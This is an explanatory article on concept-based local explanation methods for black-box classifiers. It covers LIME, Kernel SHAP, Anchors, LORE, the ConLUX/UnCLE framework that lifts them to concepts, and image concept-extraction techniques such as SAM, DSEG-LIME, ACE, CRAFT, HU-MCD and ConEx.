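# Concept-based local explanations for black-box models

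## Explaining one prediction of a black-box model

A concept-based local explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model in terms that a person can name and check, such as the objects in a photograph or the topics in a film review. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a text or an image, and returns an answer, often a label with a probability. Between 2016 and 2018, computer scientists published four well-known methods for explaining single answers: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors and LORE. On texts and images, these methods usually explain an answer by single words or patches of pixels. More recent work applies them to concepts, using large pretrained models (networks already trained on huge collections of text or images) to find and edit the concepts. In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) convert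 all four methods to work on concepts in one framework, UnCLE. In an earlier version of the paper, from October 2024, they called the framework ConLUX, tested it on partly different models and got different numbers.

### Why use only inputs and outputs

A black-box model is one that an explainer can query for outputs without using its internals. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) use the term both for models whose internals are unknown to the observer and for models whose internals are visible but that no human can interpret. Their examples include neural networks and patchworks of legacy software and hand-written rules. Whether the internals are unknown or uninterpretable hardly matters for an explainer that only sends inputs and records outputs.

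Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using only a model's outputs. One is that model architectures keep changing. An explainer that depends on one network's internals has to be rebuilt for the next, while one that needs only outputs works with any model that produces them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had already required explainers to work with any model, partly so that users could compare rival models with the same tool.

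The other reason is that many of the strongest models are closed. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces to most widely deployed language models provide, at best, log-probabilities for a few likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). The Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide even those.

One workaround would be to study a similar model whose weights are public and assume that the closed one works the same way. Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed each model's odds of answering yes rather than no. They then compared each pair of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a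 linear fit on the other's explains. The median r² was 0.72 for the answers themselves and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that agree on an answer often differ in which sentences affect it. Part of the gap arises because two models that are usually right will agree on answers for that reason alone, and the gap narrows once the comparison accounts for the correct answer.

The same experiment also examined attention patterns, the weights with which a language model relates each token to the others. These patterns were very similar across the open models (median r² between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on how the researchers aggregated them), but they predicted almost nothing about which deletions changed the output (median r² below 0.01). Access to a model's internals does not automatically show which parts of an input mattered. Deleting a part and checking whether the output changes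 is a fairly direct way to find out.

These explanations require many queries to the model. In the LIME experiments, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 5,000 changed inputs took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one image prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes. With a commercial model every query costs money. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) argues that the total cost for a model like GPT-4o is too high for ordinary use, and proposes cheaper stand-in models. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, take the closed model's output as fixed and compute the explanation on a small open model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes an interpreter that is trained in advance and then needs no calls to the closed model. All three methods use a second model in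 place of the one under study, so they also risk the disagreement that Chlenski and colleagues measured.

### Why the explanation is local

A local explanation describes how a model behaves on one input and on inputs close to it. A global explanation would describe the model's behavior on all inputs, but for a large network it is usually either unreadable or wrong. Local methods rely on the assumption, described by Guidotti and colleagues, that the boundary between decisions may be simple near a single case even if it is arbitrarily complicated overall.

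An explanation of one prediction may not hold for other inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) show this in *Anchors* with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive prediction. Anyone who assumed it had the same effect in a review containing "not good" would predict the model's output wrongly, even though the explanation was accurate for the first sentence.

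Someone also has to define "close to it" by choosing a neighbourhood, which is the distribution of changed inputs on which the method fits or tests its explanation. Two explainers with different neighbourhoods can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong.

### The three steps that the methods share

Liu and colleagues describe LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors and LORE as variations on one workflow. Below, f is the model and x is the input.

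1. Split x into d units, and for each unit set up a yes-or-no test of whether an input still has it. The original x passes all d tests.
2. Draw many lists of 0s and 1s of length d, and turn each list b into a real input z that keeps the units marked 1 and lacks the units marked 0.
3. Run the model on every z, and learn a simple description of how f(z) depends on b.

If each word is one unit, the sentence "This movie is not bad" corresponds to the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The list (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) switches off the fourth word, and if switching off means deletion, z is "This movie is bad". A program could try all 32 lists for a five-word sentence, but a 200-word review has 2²⁰⁰ lists, so the methods use a sample of them.

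For images, the usual unit is the superpixel, a patch of adjacent, similar-looking pixels. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into these patches without any information about what the image shows.

Step two involves more choice than it seems to, because a 0 has no natural meaning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the step as a mapping z = hₓ(b), where the subscript shows that the mapping is specific to one input. A list of five digits can stand for a sentence only because the original sentence is there to be edited. A 1 always means "leave this as it was", but methods differ on what to do with a 0. LIME greys out a superpixel. For text, *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's descendants, reports that implementations either remove the word or replace it with a placeholder such as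 "UNK". The Anchors paper swaps in another word of the same part of speech, preferring similar words, and covers unwanted superpixels with parts of a different picture. The explanation is built from the model's outputs on these odd inputs.

LORE fits the scheme less well than the other methods. Its units are conditions like "age at most 25", and it finds each cut-off while learning in step three instead of fixing it in step one. Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE for tables of records, such as loan applications, and for decisions with two outcomes. Liu and colleagues also apply it to texts and images, where it uses a fixed set of units, as the other methods do.

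What comes out at the end differs from method to method:

- LIME (2016) returns a short list of units with weights, positive where a unit's presence raises the model's score for a label and negative where it lowers it.
- Kernel SHAP (2017) returns a number for every unit, such that the numbers and a base value add up to the model's output for x.
- Anchors (2018) returns an if-then rule, and while the units in the rule stay in place the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever happens to the rest.
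- LORE (2018) returns a rule that covers the decision, together with counterfactual rules, which list small changes that would reverse it.

An invented loan case from the LORE paper illustrates the last form. A 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for 10,000 and is refused. The rule is that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000 are refused. Under one counterfactual rule, applicants over 25 who ask for at most 5,000 get the loan, and under another, clerks with a car get it.

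These methods are old by the field's standards but still widely used. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025. They also group the known complaints into five types: samples that miss the local boundary, simple models that fit the black box poorly, output that users cannot interpret, results that change from run to run, and slowness. They trace some of the poor fit to the choice of units, which concept-based methods replace.

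### What is wrong with words and patches

A text classifier may compute with a long vector of numbers for each word, and an image classifier with three colour values for each pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that an explanation should not use such features merely because the model does. They proposed using the presence or absence of words and image patches (superpixels) instead, because people could understand these. Proponents of concept-based explanations argue that explanations need to be easier still to understand.

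In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues illustrate the complaint with two cases. In the first, LIME gives a high weight to the word "however" in a film review, although the word expresses no opinion of the film. A reader learns that the model's output is sensitive to the word but has to guess why. The word may mark a turn from praise to criticism, or it may have been common in one class of the training reviews. In the second case, the explanation for a photograph with the label "punching bag" is a scatter of superpixels. To use it, a reader first has to work out which object in the picture the patches belong to, if they belong to a single object.

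The explanations in both cases are hard to read. Such units also limit what an explanation can express. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is a property of the whole picture, so no selection of patches to keep or grey out can isolate it. However carefully the method samples, it will produce a list of patches that misrepresents the model.

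The word "concept" has no settled definition in this literature. ConLUX requires that a concept can be described in plain language and that a person can check whether a given input has it. "There is a dog in the picture" meets both requirements, and so does "the characters in the film are believable", although two people might disagree about whether the latter is true of a given film. An image's sepia tone also qualifies. A typical superpixel does not, because it can rarely be described except by its position.

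Read literally, the two conditions are probably broader than intended. "The review contains the word 'however'" is in plain language and anyone can check it, but the word isn't relevant to judging a film. In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues name a further requirement, that concepts be meaningful to end-users. The definition also has no condition about the model, so a property can meet it by being easy to describe and check, even if it has no effect on the output.

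### Easier to read and closer to the model

Advocates of concept-based explanations tend to combine two separate claims. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that concept-based approaches make explanations both more faithful and more understandable to end-users. Understandability depends on who reads the explanation, while faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how well the explanation matches what the model does, regardless of who reads it. Ribeiro and colleagues listed the two as distinct criteria in 2016, and their examples show that the two can differ greatly.

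One of those examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of its test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation looked like nonsense, but it revealed a real fault, because the classifier did rely on those words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism". An explanation based on religious topics would have read far better but left the fault hidden. A concept such as "the message includes header text" is also easy to describe and check, and it could have exposed the fault, but only if a person or system had proposed it.

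The "however" example alone therefore doesn't show whether LIME's explanation is accurate. If the film-review model does react strongly to that word, the explanation is accurate but unhelpful, and a tidier one in terms of plot and acting might be less accurate.

In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues kept a few patches of a dog fixed and replaced the rest of the image with other pictures. The Inception-V3 network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for images showing the dog under water, in the sky, or attached to a human body. An explanation that named the object "dog" would be quicker to understand than a handful of patches, but it would leave out that parts of the dog were enough for the prediction.

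In the sepia example, by contrast, a concept improves both readability and faithfulness. Whether concepts help on either count depends on the model and on which concepts are on the list. Researchers can test faithfulness by querying the model on further changed inputs and comparing its outputs with what the explanation implies, but testing understanding requires human participants. The Anchors paper proposes a measure called human precision, which is the fraction of predictions people get right among the cases where they feel confident about what the model will do. People score well only when they can follow the explanation and it is true of the model, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell which condition failed.

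## What changes when a method explains in concepts

LIME, Kernel SHAP, Anchors and LORE share three steps. Liu and colleagues change the first two, which are the yes-or-no tests and the way of building an input for each pattern of answers, and leave the rest of each method unchanged. A method changed this way is called a lifted method because it moves up from words and pixels to concepts.

### The lift, step by step

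In the original methods, each yes-or-no test, or predicate, fixes some of the input's values. Suppose that unit i occupies a set of positions Sᵢ in the input x, such as one word slot in a review or all the pixels of one superpixel. Its feature predicate is

pᵢ(z) = 1 if z has the same values as x at every position in Sᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

A concept predicate tests for a property instead:

qᵢ(z) = 1 if z has property i, and 0 otherwise.

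A feature predicate and a concept predicate can give different results for the same text. Suppose a one-line review reads "Every character felt real", each of four word tests checks for one of its words, and a concept test checks for "the characters are believable". If "No" replaces "Every", the review still passes three of the word tests but fails the concept test. The sentence "I forgot that I was watching actors" fails all four word tests but passes the concept test. A program can check a feature predicate by comparing values, but a person or another model has to judge whether a concept predicate holds.

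Lifting a method means replacing its set of feature predicates, P, with a usually much smaller set of concept predicates, Pᶜ. The first two steps then work as follows.

1. A concept extractor, which is a pretrained model, proposes d properties that x has. Their tests make up Pᶜ, and x itself has the concept vector (1, …, 1).
2. The method draws concept vectors b from {0,1}ᵈ, the set of all lists of d zeros and ones. A concept-to-input mapping c: {0,1}ᵈ → X, where X is the set of all possible inputs, renders each vector as a real text or image z = c(b).

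The mapping c has the role that hₓ had for words and patches. The third step can stay the same because the learning algorithm uses only the pairs (b, f(z)), not z itself. LIME fits its weights to columns of zeros and ones in the same way whether a 1 means "the fourth word is still there" or "there is a truck in the picture".

For the same reason, the algorithm cannot separate the black box's effect from the mapping's. It learns a description of f(c(b)), the mapping followed by the black box. Suppose a language model turns the vectors into reviews and writes more warmly whenever the vector specifies believable characters. A classifier that responds only to warm prose will then seem to respond to the characters. More samples won't fix this, since every sample passes through the same mapping.

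Lifting also changes the neighbourhood in which LIME explains a classifier's behaviour, from copies of a review with words missing to whatever texts c produces. These may be complete reviews that share few words with the original.

### Why the mapping is easy for words and hard for topics

Ideally, qᵢ(c(b)) = bᵢ for every concept i and every vector b, meaning that the rendered input has each concept marked 1 and lacks each concept marked 0. The mapping should also return the original input when every entry is 1, so that c(1, …, 1) = x, and leave anything that no concept covers unchanged.

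Masking words meets all of these conditions with a line or two of code. Word slots don't overlap, so a program can mask any combination of them without changing the others. A masked slot no longer holds the original word, so its test fails, as it should. If nothing is masked, the text stays the same.

The masked texts may still be unusual inputs for the black box. In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, as one of their sentiment classifiers. They stated in the prompt that a placeholder would stand for masked words and that the text might be empty. A conventional classifier takes only a text and returns a label, so users can't give it such a warning.

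Concepts have no fixed positions in a text. Suppose the concepts for a review are "the plot is gripping" and "the story is hard to follow". The sentence "I lost track of who was who, but I couldn't look away" expresses both, so deleting it removes both. Removing only one requires rewriting the sentence.

A 0 in the vector is also ambiguous. A review gets a 0 for "the characters are believable" whether it calls the characters wooden or never mentions them, but a sentiment classifier will probably treat these two reviews very differently.

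Some vectors may not match any sensible text. If one concept is "the film is funny" and another is "the film is funny from start to finish", no text can fit a vector that includes the second but not the first. Word masks never conflict like this. Most other vectors fit thousands of texts, which differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and any of these differences can change the classifier's output. A mapping for topics therefore has to select one text. In the 2024 version, Llama 3.1 wrote a new sentence to fit the listed concepts.

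Using newly written text also changes what the original methods guarantee. After the lift, Kernel SHAP's attributions and base value add up to the model's output for c(1, …, 1) instead of its output for x. These outputs may differ if the mapping rewrites the review even when every concept is switched on.

Objects in photographs are closer to words than to topics because each object occupies a definite set of pixels. This means c can cover those pixels and leave the others, much as LIME greys out a superpixel. When c works this way, the test for "truck" is formally still a feature predicate, with the truck's outline as Sᵢ. Lifting an image method then mostly amounts to better segmentation, whereas lifting a text method changes the units, the rendering and the kind of text that the classifier reads. A gain in faithfulness is therefore easier to trace to the choice of units for images than for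 texts.

### ConLUX and UnCLE

A number from ConLUX says nothing about UnCLE, because the two versions rest on different experiments.

The 2024 version of ConLUX used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to extract ten concepts from each review, and Llama 3.1 to render the concept vectors. It explained two sentiment classifiers, Llama 3.1 and the older language model BERT, on 200 reviews from the Large Movie Review Dataset. For images, it took concepts from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in a picture, and explained three classifiers (YOLOv8, a Vision Transformer and ResNet-50) on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

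Llama 3.1 generated the changed reviews and was also the black box that classified them in half of the text experiments. Text that a model generated may well be unusually easy for it to classify, which would make its behavior look simpler than it is on reviews written by people. The BERT experiments are the better guide here because BERT generated none of the texts.

The 2024 tests measured only faithfulness. Liu and colleagues ran each of the four methods with and without the lift, with other settings equal. They also merged lifted Kernel SHAP and lifted LORE into a "unified" explanation and compared it with two earlier concept-based methods, the Textual Bottleneck Model (TBM) for text and Explain Any Concept (EAC) for images.

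UnCLE, the February 2026 version, extends the framework to multimodal models, which take text and pictures together. Its main claim about faithfulness is based on a comparison with other concept-based methods, whereas the 2024 paper focused on comparisons with the unlifted originals. It also includes a questionnaire in which people used lifted Anchors, lifted LORE or EAC to predict how a model would classify further images.

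The researchers also changed their account of the central idea. In 2024 they put concept extraction first, while in 2026 they name perturbation by large pretrained models, which the mapping c carries out, as the key insight. The framework doesn't require a particular extractor or mapping, so newer models can replace GPT-3.5, SAM and Llama 3.1, which were used in the 2024 experiments.

The researchers have narrowed their claim to novelty. The 2024 paper stated that, to their knowledge, all existing methods that could be applied to any model gave explanations in terms of features, while every concept-based method was tied to one type of model or task. EAC, for example, uses internal information from the model it explains. By 2026 they acknowledged that other concept-based methods work with any model, but criticised them for offering mostly attributions (a number for each concept) and neglecting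 sufficient conditions and counterfactuals. UnCLE's claimed novelty is therefore now mainly that it extends Anchors and LORE from features to concepts.

Neither ConLUX nor UnCLE seems to have appeared at a conference or in a journal by the middle of 2026. In *Publications*, co-author Haonan Yu lists three other papers from 2026 but not these two. Senior author Zhang (2026) also omits them from a CV dated 11 April. That CV includes ReX, an earlier framework by Liu and Zhang that adds information about time to existing explainers, which the AAAI conference accepted in 2025. Papers still under review would be missing from both lists, so their absence doesn't mean that reviewers rejected them. As far as the public record shows, only the researchers themselves have checked the results.

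### An invented example: truck, house and grass

This example and its numbers are invented. A photograph is filled by a truck (T), a house (H) behind it, and the grass (G) around them. An image classifier gives the label "pickup" a probability of 0.90 for this photograph, and it outputs "pickup" whenever that probability is above 0.5.

An extractor outlines the three objects, so d = 3 and there are 2³ = 8 concept vectors. Suppose the mapping paints grey over every object marked 0 and leaves the others untouched. A program renders all eight pictures, sends each to the classifier and records the probability of "pickup".

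| Concept vector (T, H, G) | Picture sent to the classifier | Probability of "pickup" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | The original photograph | 0.90 | pickup |
| 110 | Truck and house, with grey where the grass was | 0.85 | pickup |
| 101 | Truck and grass, with grey where the house was | 0.80 | pickup |
| 100 | Truck alone on grey | 0.40 | not pickup |
| 011 | House and grass, with a grey patch in the shape of the truck | 0.20 | not pickup |
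| 010 | House alone on grey | 0.10 | not pickup |
| 001 | Grass alone on grey | 0.10 | not pickup |
| 000 | Plain grey | 0.05 | not pickup |

The program changes nothing for row 111. It paints over the grass for 110, the house for 101 and the truck for 011. It paints over two objects for each of the rows 100, 010 and 001, and all three for 000, which leaves a blank picture.

The classifier never predicts "pickup" without the truck, but the truck alone is not enough. Painting over only the house in the full photograph lowers the probability of "pickup" by 0.10, and painting over only the grass lowers it by 0.05. If these effects added up, painting over both would lower it by 0.15. Instead, the probability falls by 0.50 and the prediction changes. The classifier apparently needs some surroundings as well as the truck, and either the house or the grass is enough.

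The truck's effect also depends on what else is in the picture. Removing it lowers the score by 0.70 when the house and the grass are both present, 0.75 with only the house, 0.70 with only the grass, and 0.35 with neither. No single number describes the truck's effect in all four settings, so a method that returns one number per concept has to average them somehow.

Row 011 shows how the mapping affects the results. Its probability of 0.20 is twice that of the house alone or the grass alone. House and grass together may suggest a driveway with a vehicle, or the classifier may be responding to the truck-shaped hole. The table doesn't show which, but a mapping that uses an image generator to fill the hole with more house and grass might help. If the probability then fell to 0.10, the outline would be the more likely cause. Changing the mapping in this way produces a new set of eight numbers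 for the same photograph and classifier.

### What a small number of concepts buys

With three concepts, anyone can read the whole table. Ten concepts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which are too many to read comfortably but easy for a program to enumerate. Cutting the same photograph into fifty superpixels would give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion. At one query per second, the ten-concept table takes 17 minutes and the fifty-superpixel table about 36 million years.

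Enumeration removes sampling error and the variation it causes between runs. When the whole table is available, a program can compute exactly the average effect of each concept or the share of rows in which a rule holds.

Even without full enumeration, the same number of queries covers a larger share of the possible vectors when d is small. In most of their 2024 experiments with LIME and Kernel SHAP, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per explanation, with and without the lift. If the draws are uniform, 1,000 samples will include about 640 of the 1,024 possible vectors for ten concepts, but less than one in a trillion of those for fifty superpixels. Some of the advantage of a lifted method may therefore come from having fewer units, whatever those units are.

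A segmentation algorithm can also keep the number of units small by cutting a photograph into ten large patches, which give the same 1,024 combinations as ten concepts. A patch that large will often contain parts of different objects, so its score would be hard to interpret, while ten objects can each still have a name. Comparing ten concepts with ten patches would show how much the concepts themselves contribute to faithfulness.

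Enumerating every concept vector is less conclusive for texts, because Llama 3.1 may write a different review each time it receives the same vector. A run of 1,024 queries therefore covers every vector but only one of the many texts that fit each. Averaging over five texts per vector would take 5,120 queries to the black box and 5,120 calls to Llama 3.1.

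## Finding concepts in images

In the truck example, an extractor had already outlined the truck, the house and the grass. If the explained model is a black box, the extractor has to find such concepts using only the picture and what it learned about pictures in its own training. Researchers who can read the model's internals can also look for concepts in the numbers the model computes before it produces its answer.

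### Outlining objects with Segment Anything

SAM, which Meta released in 2023, takes a picture and a prompt, such as a point or a box. It returns an unlabeled mask, which is the set of pixels belonging to the thing at that spot. To segment a whole picture automatically, a program prompts SAM at every point on a grid and collects the masks. A point on a car door lies on both the door and the car, and SAM can outline either, so the collected masks often overlap or sit inside one another.

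EAC treats these masks as concepts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023), earlier concept-based methods either needed people to annotate examples or worked only with a fixed set of concepts. EAC avoids both limitations by running SAM on the image. It then scores the masks using a stand-in for the explained model that takes little compute to run. Liu and colleagues kept all of EAC's extraction settings for UnCLE. Since both methods start from the same kind of masks, any difference between their results on images should come from the later steps.

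Overlapping masks cause problems in those later steps. If one mask covers a car and another covers its door, a concept vector with 0 for the car and 1 for the door describes a door without a car. This conflict cannot arise between superpixels because they don't overlap.

SAM can also outline the wrong things in images unlike everyday photographs. The survey warns that someone could misapply EAC to medical images and explain a prediction with unrelated concepts. Many things that matter to a radiologist, such as a slight change in tissue density, have no sharp edge for a segmenter to follow.

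### Arranging the segments in a tree

DSEG-LIME, introduced in *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024), uses the overlap between masks. It replaces LIME's superpixels with segments that it builds as follows.

1. SAM segments the picture from a grid of points.
2. The program drops every mask smaller than 500 pixels.
3. For each pair of masks s₁ and s₂, it computes |s₁ ∩ s₂| / |s₂|, the share of s₂ that lies inside s₁. It uses these shares to arrange the masks in a tree, with wholes above their parts.
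4. It keeps the top level of the tree and assigns every pixel that no mask covers to the nearest segment.

LIME then scores the segments as usual. As an invented example of step three, if the car's mask has 10,000 pixels and the door's mask has 1,200, all inside the car's, then the share of the door inside the car is 1 and the share of the car inside the door is 0.12. The door therefore goes below the car in the tree. At the top level, the car is a single unit and no longer conflicts with the door.

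A user who wants more detail can ask for a second round, in which the program splits only the segments that scored highest in the first. If a picture has eight top-level segments with five parts each, splitting only one of them gives LIME about a dozen units to score instead of forty. Knab and colleagues warn that with many units, two runs on the same picture can contradict each other. They used only the top level in their main experiments.

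Splitting only the high-scoring parts of an image can miss details that affect the score. If a car's wheels raise the score for a label and its open door lowers it by the same amount, the car as a whole scores about zero, so the program never splits it.

Step four also has a drawback, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the concepts less distinct. If SAM outlines a boat but leaves the water around it unsegmented, the nearest water becomes part of the boat's segment. If the classifier relies on that water, LIME attributes the water's influence to the boat.

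### Parts and attributes in UnCLE

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues try two kinds of concept that are finer than whole objects. One kind comes from HIPIE, a segmentation model that combines image and text features and returns objects and their parts. UnCLE can use HIPIE's output without further changes, and the researchers show a LIME explanation of one picture with concepts at several levels. They report no faithfulness scores for this setup, so it is unclear whether parts give better explanations than whole objects.

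The other kind of concept is an attribute, such as an object's colour or texture, rather than a region of the image. A mask only lets the program keep or remove a bus, but by changing an attribute it can repaint the bus and leave everything else about it unchanged. This separates the effect of the colour from the effect of the object.

UnCLE took these attributes from a dataset whose objects already have labels for properties like colour and texture, rather than finding them in the pictures. The trial shows that the rest of the framework can handle attributes once it has them. For a new photograph, a user would still need a model that proposes them.

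### Asking for a concept by name

Newer segmenters accept text prompts. *SAM 3* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes a model that takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example image, or both, and returns a mask for every matching object in the picture. Meta trained it on data with 4 million different concept labels, including hard negatives (phrases that are easy to mistake for a match). By Meta's own measurements, it doubles the accuracy of earlier systems at this task.

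A text-promptable segmenter solves two problems of the original SAM. Each mask comes with a name, and the user's phrase sets the level of detail, so asking for "car door" doesn't also return the hinge. The phrase can also specify some attributes, so "yellow school bus" excludes buses of other colours.

However, someone has to supply the phrases. Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, object that an audit shouldn't assume anyone knows in advance which concepts a picture contains. If nobody supplies a phrase for the copyright notice in the corner of a photograph, the segmenter won't return it, and the explanation can't mention it even if the classifier depends on it. The original SAM might have outlined the notice, but without labelling it.

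### Putting names on unnamed segments

Another option is to segment the image first and ask a multimodal language model what each segment shows. Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested how well this works with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters: LLaVA 1.6, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen2.5-VL. None was trained for the task. They gave each model an enlarged crop around a region and asked it to name the region in one word.

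The abstract reports 62% to 88% accuracy on objects and consistent trends across datasets. Those percentages apply to only one of the three datasets, PASCAL-Part, which has 20 object classes. Each range below runs from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Dataset | Classes in the dataset | Objects named correctly | Parts named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 objects, 89 parts | 62.2–88.6% | 15.5–51.1% |
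| LIP | 1 object (person), 19 parts | 81.8–99.9% | 14.4–48.1% |
| ADE20K | About 3,000 labels in total | 4.0–26.6% | 6.1–43.7% |

The high object scores on LIP mean little, because every object in that dataset is a person. The low scores on ADE20K are closer to what a user would face with arbitrary photographs, but they reflect the way answers were scored as well as the large number of labels. For PASCAL-Part and LIP, the prompt listed the permitted answers. ADE20K has too many labels to list in a prompt, so the models answered freely and a program matched each answer to the most similar label, or to "unknown" if no label was similar enough. The program assigned "unknown" to LLaVA's answers for 61% of the objects. Some of the errors may come from this matching, because an answer that a person would accept counts as wrong if the program matches it to a different label.

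In another respect, the test was easier than real use because the regions came from human annotations, whereas an explainer would have to work with whatever SAM outlined. Accuracy on small regions also depends on how the crops are prepared. In a trial with Qwen2.5-VL on 500 pictures, enlarging the crops to 512 by 512 pixels raised accuracy on parts from 44% to 51%. The study didn't test models larger than these four, which may well do better.

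A lifted method can score a segment that has no name. For example, UnCLE's instruction to its image editor refers only to "this area", and an explanation can show the segment by highlighting it. A wrong name is worse than no name, because it may lead a reader to draw a false conclusion from a correct score. Names for parts are correct about half the time, so it seems safer to show the segment's outline along with any name.

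### Concepts from the explained model's activations

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), these are arranged in activation maps, grids that roughly preserve the layout of the picture. If two image regions produce similar activations, the network processes them in a similar way, whether or not they look alike to a person. Several methods use this similarity to find concepts.

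*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, one of the first methods for automatically finding concepts in images. ACE takes many pictures of one class, cuts them into patches called superpixels, sends each patch through the network separately and clusters the patches by their activations. A cluster might contain wheels from many different cars. ACE then discards outliers and measures how sensitive the class score is to each remaining cluster. A person has to work out what the patches in each cluster have in common.

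In one test, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly stitched together patches from the important clusters. For some classes, the network still classified the resulting image correctly. The patches apparently contained much of what the network used, and their arrangement mattered little. The researchers also report rare cases in which a concept failed their criteria.

ACE's main weakness is how it feeds patches to the network. The network requires a full image of a fixed size, so ACE pads each patch with a uniform colour and enlarges it. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that this distorts the patch's proportions, hides its original size and adds noise to the activations. They also criticise ACE for discarding segments and clusters without measuring how much information is lost.

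CRAFT avoids the padding by cutting the pictures into squares, although it still has to enlarge them. It collects the activations in a matrix A, with one row for each square and one column for each activation channel, and looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UW,

where no entry of U or W is negative. Each row of W is a concept, in the form of a recurring pattern of activations, and U records how much of each concept every square contains. Because nothing can be negative, the concepts in a square can only add up and never cancel out, which makes it easier to think of them as ingredients. But the ingredients have no names. CRAFT illustrates a concept with sample pictures and highlighted regions, and Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, note that people find it hard to put these concepts into words. A CRAFT concept that nobody can describe would not count as a concept under the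 definition that Liu and colleagues used for ConLUX.

Grobrügge and colleagues try to find recognisable concepts by combining activations with SAM. Their method, HU-MCD, runs SAM on a set of pictures and keeps the finest available division into masks that each cover at least 1% of the picture. It sends every segment through the network with its mask, and at each layer after the first it discards activations that depend only on hidden pixels. The segments therefore don't need to be padded or enlarged.

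If SAM cuts out a background precisely, the segment's outline can still reveal the missing object, because the gap has that object's shape, like the truck-shaped hole in the earlier example. HU-MCD therefore trims the edges of masks that cover more than a quarter of the picture.

HU-MCD then clusters the segments by their activations. For each cluster, it finds the few directions in which the activations vary most and treats the space that they span as one concept. Let φ stand for a picture's activations in the last hidden layer. The method splits φ into one component for each of the m concepts and a remainder that no concept covers:

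φ = φ₁ + … + φₘ + φᵣ.

The network computes its score for a class by multiplying φ by a list of weights w, so the score splits in the same way:

w·φ = w·φ₁ + … + w·φₘ + w·φᵣ.

Each term w·φᵢ is the contribution of concept i to this one prediction. The last term, w·φᵣ, is the part the concepts don't explain. HU-MCD makes a similar calculation for a whole class and reports a completeness score. In the example Grobrügge and colleagues use to introduce the method, the score is 0.66 out of 1, so the concepts leave about a third unexplained. SAM alone can't provide such a score because it has no information about the classifier. Grobrügge and colleagues also ran a study to check whether people could understand the concepts.

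*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order and starts from words. The language model GPT-4o first lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" and "yellow legs" for the green heron. GroundedSAM, which combines SAM with a detector that accepts text, then searches the class's pictures for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the pictures and its regions cover at least 20% of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

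For each concept k, ConEx computes a concept activation vector:

vₖ = (mean activations of segments that show k) − (mean activations of segments that show other concepts).

This vector is a direction in the network's activations, unlike the lists of zeros and ones that lifted methods use. ConEx compares this vector with a new picture's activation maps to find where the concept appears. It then combines the result with a relevance map, computed backwards through the network, and with the drop in class probability when it blanks out the concept's region. It outputs a named heat map for each concept.

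These vectors match a concept more closely when they are built from precisely outlined segments than from whole pictures, which also include the concept's surroundings. Elisha and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each vector and new segments showing the same concept. It averaged 0.68 for vectors built from outlined segments and 0.59 for vectors built from whole pictures.

ConEx's performance also depends on its thresholds. Elisha and colleagues compared settings with a deletion test, which removes the highlighted pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's confidence. Lower scores are better. ConEx scored about 8.5 with its usual thresholds. Raising both to 40% cut the list to 1,022 concepts and worsened the score to 10.6, probably because useful concepts were missing. Looser thresholds let in 5,835 concepts, many of them noisy, and worsened the score to 11.8.

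### What access to the internals buys

All of these methods need activations, and most also need gradients or weights, so they cannot be used on closed models. They also depend on the type of network. HU-MCD's masking works only for CNNs. ConEx can explain a whole class for Vision Transformers, but it cannot produce heat maps for single images, because a transformer mixes information between distant patches and does not preserve each concept's location.

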